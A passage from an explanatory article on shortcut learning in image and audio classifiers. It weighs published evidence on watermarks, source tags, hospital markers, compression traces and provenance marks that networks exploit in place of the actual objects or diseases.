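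Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour when the simple feature was less accurate than the complex ones, so it does not seem to arise only because the digit was right every time and left no errors for the photograph to correct. They made artificial data with 50 numbers per example. A simple rule based on one number was right 95% of the time, and a more complex rule based on any one of the other 49 was always right. Small networks scored 94% to 95% on test data, but fell to 50% when the researchers randomised the number used by the simple rule. When trained on data without that number, the same networks learned the complex rules and scored 100%.

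The networks given the simple number scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, more than a rule with 95% accuracy could achieve. Presumably they memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a rule that covers them. Searching over training settings such as the learning rate did not change the result. In related tests on their artificial datasets, the researchers also tried averaging several networks and training on deliberately altered examples, but the networks still ignored the complex features.

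How much of this applies to watermarks is less certain. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the evidence for such extreme behaviour came from partly artificial images, because nobody had a general definition of "feature" that worked for natural images. They define the term rigorously, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features in real data are simple.

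Some supporting evidence comes from more ordinary data. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites a study by Jo and Bengio in which a filter that altered the surface statistics of the training images drastically degraded test performance. It also cites Rahaman and colleagues, who found that networks first learn "low-frequency" functions, which are rules whose output changes slowly as the input changes. This kind of frequency is unrelated to how coarse or fine the detail in the picture is. For example, a line of small print is full of fine detail, but "strokes in the bottom left corner mean horse" is still a simple rule.

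### The horse classifier

One classifier learned almost exactly that rule. It was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare methods of recognising 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first reported the problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), including most of the same researchers, investigated it further.

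The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older method that works in fixed steps, rather than a neural network. It turns the photograph grey, describes the edges in many small patches, and measures how these patches deviate from 256 typical patterns. It does this for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, including each quarter. A linear support vector machine then multiplies each measurement by a learned weight and adds up the results, much like the score in the invented example. Because the bottom left quarter has its own measurements, training can give a high weight to a pattern that occurs only there.

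About a fifth of the horse photographs came from an online archive of horse pictures and carried a source tag at the bottom or bottom left. Bach and colleagues noticed the tag when they computed attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the output. In the Fisher vector classifier's map for one tagged photograph, almost all of the contribution came from the corner with the tag.

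Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by moving the tag. The classifier no longer found a horse in a horse photograph after they edited the tag out, but it found one in a picture of a sports car on a meadow after they pasted the tag in. These are individual examples, but they also compared the tagged and untagged horse photographs in the test set, and the classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged ones.

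A tag can matter a great deal even when only a fifth of the horse photographs carry it, because its presence changes the log-odds of a horse much more than its absence does. Suppose the tag also appears on 0.1% of all other photographs (an invented figure). Its presence then multiplies the odds of a horse by 200, which adds 5.3 to the log-odds, whereas its absence subtracts only 0.2. The tag can therefore decide the classification wherever it appears, but the classifier needs other evidence to recognise the remaining horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the attribution maps into groups and found that the classifier also used the wooden hurdles at riding competitions.

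Popular accounts tend to simplify this story. TU Darmstadt's *Trust in AI but not blindly* describes an imaginary company whose AI recognises horses only by a copyright notice in the bottom right corner of the photographs. The real classifier came from a research benchmark, and its tag was on the left. It also can't have relied on the tag alone, because four out of five horse photographs had none. Its average precision for horses, which measures how reliably it ranks pictures with horses above pictures without them, was 80.45%, far higher than a rule based only on the tag would score.

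The researchers also compared the Fisher vector classifier with a deep network, whose output was virtually unchanged when they cut out the tag. The story is therefore not evidence that neural networks rely on such tags. The deep network's average precision for horses was 81.60%, hardly better than the Fisher vector classifier's. For sheep, the deep network scored 74.04% and the Fisher vector classifier 49.58%, and over all 20 classes they scored 72.12% and 59.99%. When a method is much weaker in general but almost level on one class, it may be using something other than the object, though a near tie can have other causes.

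Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the deep network's better behaviour largely to its earlier training on ImageNet. ImageNet has classes for zebras and for sorrels, which are reddish horses, so the network already had features for horse-like animals before it encountered the tag. That fits the earlier calculation, in which adding true features weakened the mark's influence. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the two systems also differed in design, and the deep network learned the 20 classes from the 2012 edition of the collection instead of the 2007 edition.

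The same deep network did learn a different artefact, the mostly blue bands of padding around photographs of aeroplanes. Its developers had shrunk each picture until the longer side measured 256 pixels, then repeated the border pixels to make it square. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether the network relied on these bands by padding the pictures in other ways. Random noise in the bands lowered the average score for "aeroplane" more than any other change, and sky-blue bands on pictures of other objects raised it. The effect was stronger for bands above and below the picture than for bands at the sides, which makes sense for objects photographed against the sky.

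### Watermarks that come with a pretrained network

Training on ImageNet gave the deep network good features for horses, but it can also produce features for watermarks. Developers who have only a few thousand labelled images often start from a network that someone else trained on ImageNet. In the simplest case, they keep all its inner layers unchanged and train only a new last layer, which turns the existing features into scores for the new classes.

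Any feature that responds to watermarks remains in such a network. If the feature also responds to something useful, such as the printed side of a box, the new last layer may give it weight, and a watermark will then affect the new classes as well. This can happen even if the new training images contain no watermarks, so a developer who searches them for marks may find nothing wrong.

Bykov and colleagues looked for such features in their 20 ImageNet networks. Besides the scores for classes such as "carton" and "broom", they examined the last layer of features before the scores, which is the layer that developers usually reuse. For each feature, they calculated A, the chance that a random picture with a Chinese watermark activates it more strongly than a random clean picture. A feature that takes no notice of the watermark has an A of 0.5. Because some features respond to a watermark by becoming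 less active, the researchers used the larger of the two possible values as their measure of sensitivity:

d = max(A, 1 − A)

This test is demanding because it compares pictures of all kinds with one another, so the watermark has to shift a feature by more than the feature normally varies between, say, a dog and a teapot. Several networks, including DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, nevertheless had at least a few features with a d above 0.95. The characters were also small. The researchers chose them at random from the 20 most frequent Chinese characters and put them anywhere in the picture where they were fully visible.

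The telltale monitor also uses ResNet-18, but only its first layer, while Bykov and colleagues measured the last layer of features. Their result therefore doesn't show that the monitor is especially sensitive to Chinese characters, although its first layer will react to any text that overlaps a telltale, whatever the script.

As a fix, Bykov and colleagues propose leaving out the most sensitive features. They took a pretrained DenseNet-161, ranked its last features by d, and trained a new last layer to classify photographs from Caltech-256, a collection of images of everyday objects and animals. Leaving out the most sensitive 0.5% of the features significantly reduced the new classes' response to Chinese watermarks. Leaving out even 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

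The method requires few resources and no new labels, but the developer must know which watermark to look for, because the ranking comes from pictures with that watermark. Bykov and colleagues demonstrated it for one network with frozen inner layers. If a developer retrains those layers too, the remaining features can change, and the network could develop a new sensitivity to the watermark. The experiment measured how strongly the scores respond to a watermark but did not count the resulting errors, so it does not show how much the fix improves accuracy on watermarked pictures.

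### Learning without labels

Many newer networks learn their features from huge collections of images without class labels. They can still learn shortcuts such as watermarks, even though there is no label for a watermark to predict, because the training task still determines which features they learn.

CLIP is trained to match images with texts, and logos, captions and faces inside the picture are often useful for this. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to recognise that two altered crops come from the same picture. A person in the middle of a photograph is a reliable clue for this task, even if the photograph is supposed to show a fish.

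Kauffmann and colleagues ran their truck test on all three networks and added a second test with 16 kinds of fish from ImageNet. They left the networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. For the fish, they repeated the test using only pictures that also contain people, and rebalanced the classes so that the presence of a person no longer indicated the kind of fish. The table gives the accuracy in percent and, for comparison, includes an ordinary network trained on labels.

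| Network | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every picture | Fish, original | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

All four networks use the ResNet50 architecture, so the differences must come from their training methods and data. Only CLIP has a serious problem with logos, and the people mainly affect SimCLR and BarlowTwins. For CLIP, the researchers also removed the parts of an early layer that respond most to text. Accuracy with the logos then rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, which is good evidence that the text had lowered it.

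A network like CLIP therefore needs particular care on dashboards and diagnostic screens, which contain a lot of text. The supervised network handled logos better in this test, but this doesn't show that training with labels is better in general, since many of the 20 networks sensitive to Chinese characters learned from ImageNet's labels.

The chest X-ray experiment used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. Again, the researchers left the network unchanged and trained a classifier on its features. They split the data by patient, so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The training set contained 272 X-rays with COVID-19, all from the public online collection. Of the 2,720 without it, 2,552 came from the older NIH archive and only 168 from the online collection.

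These numbers would have created a strong shortcut for any network, since the rule "an image from the online collection shows COVID-19" is right for 94% of the training images. PubMedCLIP made the rule easy to learn because it gives text a lot of weight. An attribution method for pairs of images showed that PubMedCLIP rated X-rays of two COVID-19 patients as similar because both had text annotations.

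The experiment can't separate the two causes. Kauffmann and colleagues report no result for a network trained with labels on the same X-rays, and none for PubMedCLIP after removing its response to text, as they had done for CLIP. The 40% false-positive rate on the online collection is also imprecise, because the test set had only 25 images without COVID-19 from that collection, of which about ten were misclassified. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 23% and 59%. Even the lower end would be far too high for a diagnostic program, and the contrast with the NIH images, all of which were classified correctly, is hard to explain by chance.

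In the inspection experiment, the main detector, D2Neighbors, learns no weights. Its anomaly score is roughly the squared pixel-by-pixel distance between a new picture and the most similar stored pictures of defect-free products. It classes a product as defective if the score is above a threshold. Kauffmann and colleagues used the five of 15 product categories in which the detector worked well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

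This method doesn't distinguish a scratch from noise, so fine-grained differences all over the picture add to the score. Training on labelled examples of defects would have helped the detector learn to discount the noise. When the better shrinking routine smoothed the noise away, every picture's score went down, and more defects fell below the threshold. A new threshold might have caught some of them, as it would in the example with the stripped mark, but an operator who believes the images have improved is unlikely to look for one.

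How much the noise interferes depends on how the detector combines the differences. Suppose a defect changes 100 pixels by 1 unit each, and noise changes 50,000 pixels by 0.02 units each. If the detector adds the differences, the defect contributes 100 and the noise 1,000. If it squares them first, the defect still contributes 100 but the noise only 20. With the fourth power, the noise contributes 0.008. The measured F1 scores follow the same order. F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that were justified, and a perfect score is 1.

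| Detector | Original routine | Better routine |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, plain differences | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth power | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| D2Neighbors, squared, with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

On the original images, the three versions of D2Neighbors score almost the same, with a slight lead for the one that later does worst. PatchCore, which compares features from a pretrained network instead of pixels, is the least affected of the unmodified detectors but still loses 0.07. For the last two rows, the researchers blurred every image before the detector processed it. Both detectors then performed nearly the same with either routine, and both also scored higher on the original images. The blur worked because the defects in these five categories were still recognisable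 without the finest detail. It might erase a hairline crack or a thin line in a warning symbol.

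## Labels, rulers and scanner traces in medical images

Radiographers place a metal marker next to the patient to show which side of an X-ray is left or right. The marker appears near a corner of the image, and blurring the image would not hide it. Its style often differs between hospitals. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another, a network trained on X-rays from both could treat the first hospital's marker as a sign of pneumonia.

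Accounts of such failures often run three claims together:

- The artefact predicts the class. Researchers can test this by guessing the diagnosis from the artefact alone.
- A network can detect the artefact. To test this, they can train a network to name the hospital or the device.
- The network's decision depends on the artefact. Here they have to change the artefact and leave the rest of the image alone, or vary how often it accompanies the disease in the training data.

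An artefact can predict the class and be easy to see without affecting the decision. For example, the deep network's output hardly changed when researchers cut the source tag out of the horse photographs.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai Hospital (34.2% of 42,396 X-rays) than at the NIH (1.2% of 112,120) or in the Indiana University network (1.0% of 3,807).

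They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC). Like the score in the factory inspection tests, the AUC is the share of pairs that a network ranks correctly, here by placing a sick patient above a healthy one, so random guessing gives 0.5. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at any image, had an AUC of 0.861.

This figure follows almost directly from the counts. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays from the two sites came from Mount Sinai, compared with only 20% of those without pneumonia. If each X-ray with pneumonia is paired with each one without, 73% of the pairs have the pneumonia X-ray from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both X-rays come from the same site and the rule is right half the time. Together, these cases give about 0.86, so the hospital predicts the disease well.

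Networks can also detect which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it misidentified only 12 of 22,062 NIH test images and 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal marker was a strong clue, but the network didn't need it. When the researchers divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, the features at an average of 36 regions per image identified the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Each region's features also draw on neighbouring parts of the image, but covering the markers would probably not have hidden the hospital.

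To test whether a pneumonia network uses which hospital an X-ray came from, they assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals differed. They trained a network on part of each group and tested it on the rest and on the Indiana X-rays.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on both training sites | AUC in Indiana |
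|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. This is good evidence that the decision depended on the hospital. It doesn't show that the decision depended on the metal marker, because the researchers never removed or swapped the marker to see whether the pneumonia score changed. Later accounts tend to omit this distinction. For instance, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) states that a pneumonia network relied on hospital-specific markers rather than on the lungs, and cites Zech and colleagues among its sources.

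The problem can also arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network made no errors on 6,254 test images when separating portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department also predicted the disease. Zech and colleagues saw how the network told the departments apart only when they looked through the images by hand. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archived emergency images had black and white reversed and carried distinctive text. The researchers did not test whether a pneumonia network used these differences.

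### COVID-19 detectors

The same fault was more extreme during the pandemic. Developers often took all their COVID-19 images from one collection and all the others from a different one, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. Researchers at the University of Washington suspected that the published detectors had only learned to recognise which collection an image came from (Allen School, 2021).

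In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a detector the same way as the published ones. They combined 408 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 NIH X-rays from before the pandemic. For comparison, they built a second dataset whose positive and negative images both came from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Kauffmann and colleagues later used a mixture similar to the first dataset for their experiment with PubMedCLIP.

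The networks had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from their own sources, but these fell to 0.76 and 0.70 when DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on the other dataset. The network trained on the Spanish dataset failed in the same way as the other, although its dataset had seemed much safer. The Spanish dataset's negative images came from a single hospital and its positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

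The researchers used attribution maps to look for the cause. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. They also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look like positive ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. But they also added or removed side markers and altered the brightness of the borders.

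All this shows which features differ between the collections and could be useful to a detector. For evidence of dependence, the researchers edited images. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the detector's output before and after. DeGrave and colleagues give the output as log-odds, which convert to these probabilities of COVID-19:

| X-ray | Original marker | Marker from the other X-ray |
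|---|---|---|
| Without COVID-19 | about 0.0001% | 50% |
| With COVID-19 | 99.995% | 98.7% |

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score more. The decision therefore depended on the marker, and the effect in the negative image was very large. But the results don't show how often a marker would change the diagnosis, because they come from one pair of X-rays and the positive image stayed clearly positive.

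The evidence about image borders is weaker. The detector classified the artificially converted X-rays as the opposite class, but the conversion changed lungs, markers and borders at once. A more specific test concerned the patient's position. In the positive collection, the shoulders tended to lie at the top edge of the image. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, the estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about 0.001% to 0.8%, a large relative change, but the detector would still have classified the image as negative.

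It is unclear whether such detectors ever affected patients. Imaging Technology News reports evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors normally relied on laboratory tests.

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* later reported similarly mixed results. In correctly recognised cases, attribution maps highlighted the lower lungs, but also text annotations, tubes and the wires of heart monitors. The maps make it plausible that the models depend on text, but do not test whether they do.

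### Covering the label

Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and his colleagues tried hiding the text as a remedy. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes their experiment with 40,561 X-rays of wrists and other parts of the upper limb. The labels identify the radiographer or the side of the body. The team trained three networks of the same design to separate normal from abnormal X-rays. One received the original images, another received images with a black box over the labels, and the third received only the labels.

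The network given only the labels had an AUC of 0.638, so the labels predicted the diagnosis to some extent and a network could use them. Perhaps some radiographers or departments saw more injured patients than others.

A radiologist then examined attribution maps for 500 test images from each network. With the original images, 89% of the maps emphasised the label, whereas with the labels covered, 91% emphasised bones and other anatomy. The AUC rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.857.

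The network probably relied on labels less than the 89% suggests. A network that relied mainly on labels should have scored close to 0.638, so the one trained on the original images must have drawn heavily on anatomy, whatever its maps emphasised. The small rise is also unusual for a shortcut, because hiding a useful clue normally lowers the score on test images that still contain it. The labels may have harmed the network's performance more than they helped it. The researchers compared separately trained networks, but to establish how far one network's decisions depended on the labels, they would have had to cover or swap the labels after training and count the changed answers.

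Covering labels takes little effort and may well be worthwhile, but a black rectangle over a label still shows the label's position and size. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (2021) reports that Yi also advised dataset compilers to record such features where possible.

### Marks that reveal a doctor's suspicion

Some marks appear because a doctor already suspects something. Physics World mentions a skin-cancer network that turned out to rely on the rulers included for scale in photographs of cancerous lesions. Doctors are more likely to measure a mole that worries them, so a ruler in the image partly reflects their judgement. The article presents the network as dependent on the ruler but describes no test, so it is weaker evidence than the marker swap.

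Ink that a surgeon draws around a mole before removing it could reveal the same kind of suspicion. So could the small crosses that an ultrasound operator places at both ends of a lump to measure it, if the machine saves them in the image. Both effects are relatively easy to test. A dermatologist can photograph a harmless mole before and after drawing on the skin, and an ultrasound operator can save the same frame with and without the crosses. If the network's output changes, the mark is responsible, because the patient and the tissue are the same.

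A network that relies on such marks would perform well in studies, where a doctor has already picked out the lesions, but worse on a suspicious mole that nobody had noticed, where it would be most useful.

Treatment can leave similar clues. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which then shows up on the X-ray. The tube is part of the scene, not an artefact, but the danger is the same. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube and miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who doesn't have a tube yet. Because chest tubes are used in all hospitals, a test at another hospital might not reveal the problem.

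### Devices without a visible mark

Networks can also identify the scanner when an image contains no text or markers. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* describes networks trained on 17,587 X-rays to recognise fractures, five patient traits and 14 details of hospital procedure. They could predict all 20 to some degree, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner model. This result shows that a network can detect the scanner model from an X-ray, but it does not by itself show how a network recognises fractures.

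The most complete recent evidence comes from photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that can show blood vessels and the oxygen content of blood by detecting the ultrasound that tissue gives off when it absorbs laser pulses. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, examined four devices of the same commercial model. Each left its own traces in the images, such as streaks from broken sensors, ring-shaped noise or a characteristic pattern of laser energy.

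For the main experiments, they used calf images of 295 people from two of the devices. About half of these people had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that reduces blood flow to the legs. The researchers first tried to clean the images by filling in data from broken sensors, reducing the ring-shaped noise, averaging repeated recordings and aligning the depth of the skin. The visible differences mostly disappeared, but a network could still identify the device with an AUC of 1.0. On a patch of only 3 × 3 millimetres, about 1% of the picture, its AUC was 0.98 with several wavelengths of light and 0.74 with a single wavelength.

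They then trained networks to recognise the disease and varied how strongly it correlated with the device. In the original data, roughly half the people on each device were ill, so the researchers created the correlation by selecting subsets. They measured it with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when device and disease are unrelated and 1 or −1 when the device determines the diagnosis. With groups of equal size, a coefficient of 0.5 means that 75% of the people on one device are ill and 25% on the other.

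At this strength, the share of healthy people whom the network classified correctly differed by 50 percentage points between the devices (95% confidence interval 19 to 75), and the share of patients it recognised differed by 31 points (0 to 62). With balanced training data, the differences were 7 and 13 points, small enough to be due to chance. The bias was noticeable at a strength of 0.25, and at full strength the networks based their diagnoses entirely on the device.

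This study covers all three claims. The researchers built the predictive link into the data, measured how well networks detect the device, and showed that the diagnosis depended on the device when the link was present. Networks trained on balanced data did recognise the disease, with an AUC of about 0.77, so the study does not show that photoacoustic networks in general recognise the device instead of the disease. The two devices were different versions of the same model, one with the European CE mark and one without, so two devices of the same version might be harder to tell apart.

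Bender and colleagues think networks relied on the shortcut so readily because the device was much easier to recognise than the disease. If the disease were easier to diagnose, the link between device and disease might have to be stronger before networks relied on it. Bender and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiments with a transformer, a different kind of network. Delzer and Bender mention a related problem in microscopy, where networks identified cancer by staining patterns specific to a laboratory or scanner.

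### Why scores fall at a new hospital

The markers, text and noise in these cases identify a hospital, a department or a machine, and the ruler indicates that a doctor was worried about the patient. Such links depend on local habits, so they can disappear in images from another site. The network's score often falls on those images, but the new site also has different patients, and researchers disagree about how much of the fall is due to artefacts.

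DeGrave and colleagues attribute most of the gap in their COVID-19 detectors' performance between the two datasets to shortcuts. They also tested two other explanations. Simpler networks did no better on the other dataset, so an overly complex design was not the reason. The datasets also defined a positive case differently, which could matter because a laboratory test can be positive when the lungs look normal. The researchers therefore counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

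Zech and colleagues are more cautious about their pneumonia results, saying that they can't fully determine which factors caused the differences between hospitals. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 on average, compared with 47 at the NIH and 50 in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays also counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

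Their networks from single hospitals support this caution. One trained only on Mount Sinai X-rays scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. Because it was trained at one hospital, it can't have learned that one hospital has more pneumonia than another. Even a network trained at the NIH scored only 0.750 on NIH images, so more than half of the fall may be because those images were harder to classify or had less reliable labels. But the NIH network scored 0.695 at Mount Sinai, far below the 0.802 of the network trained there, which points to a problem with the NIH network.

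The frequency of a disease strongly affects the share of alarms that are correct, but it has no direct effect on the AUC, which always compares an image with the disease to one without it. Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold of a network trained on both hospitals so that it would find about 95% of pneumonia cases. On new images from these hospitals, 27.9% of its alarms were correct, compared with 1.3% in Indiana. If its false-alarm rate had stayed at 29%, about 3% of the alarms in Indiana would have been correct, because pneumonia was so rare there. Most of the fall in the share of correct alarms is therefore due to the frequency of the disease. The network also got worse, since its false-alarm rate in Indiana was 77%.

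The drop in score at a new hospital can also be larger than the harm a shortcut does there. In the experiment with five groups of patients, the network trained on data with the strongest link between Mount Sinai and pneumonia scored 0.899 on the familiar hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana, a gap of 0.258. The network trained on balanced data scored 0.732 in Indiana, so the shortcut lowered the score there by about 0.09. Most of the gap arose because the shortcut raised the score on the familiar hospitals by 0.16. The 0.09 is uncertain because the Indiana data contained only 39 X-rays with pneumonia.

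A network's performance can drop even within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a COVID-19 network at a single institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a second group that extended to January 2022. Scanners, patients and the disease itself may all have changed in the meantime.

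A network may still rely on shortcuts even if its performance falls only slightly on images from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, could still do so on such images. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both the original and the new hospital, a detector could use sex as a clue at both. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of the disease. This estimate is less certain than the fall in performance, because they showed that networks can recognise sex and X-ray direction but did not show how much their COVID-19 detectors used them.

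## Invisible marks and marks placed on purpose

After researchers removed most of the visible differences between images from two photoacoustic devices, a network could still tell the devices apart. Networks combine evidence from thousands of pixels, so differences too small to see in any one pixel can add up.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A simple classifier multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05 and adds the results. A faint pattern shifts every pixel by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. On a screen with 256 brightness levels, this is a change of two or three levels.

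Each pixel raises the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so all 10,000 pixels together raise it by 5. If the score is in log-odds, a picture's score can rise from −2.5 (a probability of 8%) to 2.5 (92%).

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because the upward and downward shifts mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of √10,000 × 0.0005, or 0.05. The pattern is a hundred times as effective because it matches the weights. An attacker can calculate such a match, but training can also produce it by accident. If the same faint pattern accompanies one class, training raises the weights where the pattern is brighter and lowers them where it is darker.

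The sum also makes the pattern a very reliable clue. Suppose each pixel varies independently from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 0.2. A shift of 0.01 in one pixel is so small by comparison that a guess based on that pixel would be right only about 51% of the time. In the weighted sum, the variation has a standard deviation of only 1, while the pattern adds 5, so a threshold halfway between the two classes would classify more than 99% of pictures correctly. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are not independent, and deep networks do more than add, so the exact figures will differ in practice.

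### Compression traces

JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail in small square blocks, which leaves faint, regular traces. PNG keeps every pixel unchanged. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined six datasets for training detectors of AI-generated images. In all six, most of the real photographs had been JPEG-compressed, while the generated images were PNG files. The compilers of one dataset had re-saved the photographs as PNG, but this does not restore the lost detail.

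To find out whether detectors use this difference, the researchers first compressed the generated test images. The detectors then missed far more of them, but this could have been because compression erased traces of the generator. The researchers therefore repeated the test with uncompressed photographs of real faces, which contain no such traces. A detector trained on Midjourney images had learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph. It recognised 80.5% of the uncompressed photographs as real, 94.8% after slight compression and 100% after strong compression.

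Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors on images that all had the same compression quality. On slightly compressed test images, average accuracy across generators rose from 53.9%, little better than guessing, to 67.2%. They also matched the images for size and subject. A ResNet50 trained on images from one generator and tested on images from all eight then scored 82.7% on average instead of 71.7%, with less than a quarter of the training images. Most of this gain probably came from matching the sizes, because equal compression alone had improved accuracy on other generators only marginally. For one pair of generators with the same image size, accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points, which suggests that size had inflated the earlier score.

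The problem persists in newer work. In one dataset described in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), all the real images share one JPEG setting and all the synthetic ones another, so a program could separate them by the file header alone. Detectors did badly on a second collection made of screenshots, which no longer carry this difference. They may have failed because the compression clue was gone or because the images were unfamiliar, and the data are not enough to tell which. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detector that seemed to improve when the test images were heavily compressed, and attributes this largely to the same difference in file formats.

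### Marks of origin

Many image generators now add an invisible mark of origin. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's system, which uses one network to add the mark to a finished image and another to detect it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable way, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) explains. Camera photographs normally have no such mark, so a developer who collects real and generated images today may well have marks only in the generated class.

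Watermarking of AI-generated images is still incomplete. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) found adequate watermarking in 38% of 50 widely used image generators. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checking service detected a SynthID mark in 36 of 200 GPT-Image-2 images, collected while OpenAI was introducing the mark, and in none of the images that were not AI-generated. At that rate, a detector could use the mark as a shortcut, like the source tag on the horse photographs, but it would still need other clues for the unmarked images.

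Whether a network can learn to recognise an invisible mark depends on the mark's design. *AWPD* (2026) trains a network to recognise whether an image contains any of several kinds of invisible mark, including SynthID. The mark in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) is designed so that only someone with the key can detect it, and an image classifier failed to learn it. A network should be unable to use a mark of this kind as a shortcut, although one classifier's failure does not prove that every network would fail.

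### A clean demonstration in sound

The clearest evidence that a mark of origin can become a shortcut comes from a study of speech, *The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, 2026). Müller and Debus trained two copies of the same detector to separate synthetic from genuine recordings. The copies differed only in their training data. For one, they added PerTh, an inaudible watermark, to every synthetic recording and left the genuine ones unmarked.

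They measured performance by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better.

| Test recordings | Trained without marks | Trained with marked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fakes marked | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| Nothing marked | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Only the genuine recordings marked | 16.4% | 74.6% |
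| Everything marked | 12.9% | 17.4% |
| ASVspoof2021 (other recordings, unmarked) | 14.3% | 23.0% |
| In-the-Wild (other recordings, unmarked) | 18.7% | 27.4% |

The first row is the test that a developer would normally run, and it makes the faulty detector look almost perfect.

The other rows show three failures. On two collections that neither detector had seen, the detector's error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than the control's. It also missed 80% of unmarked fakes at its normal threshold, against 37% for the control, and flagged 58% of marked genuine recordings, against 0.3%. The equal error rate of 74.6% is worse than guessing because the detector tends to rate a marked genuine voice as more suspicious than an unmarked fake.

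The control's error rate also varied with the marks, from 10.7% to 16.4%, but this range is much smaller than 0.7% to 74.6%, so the difference must come from the training data. Two other types of detector showed the same pattern.

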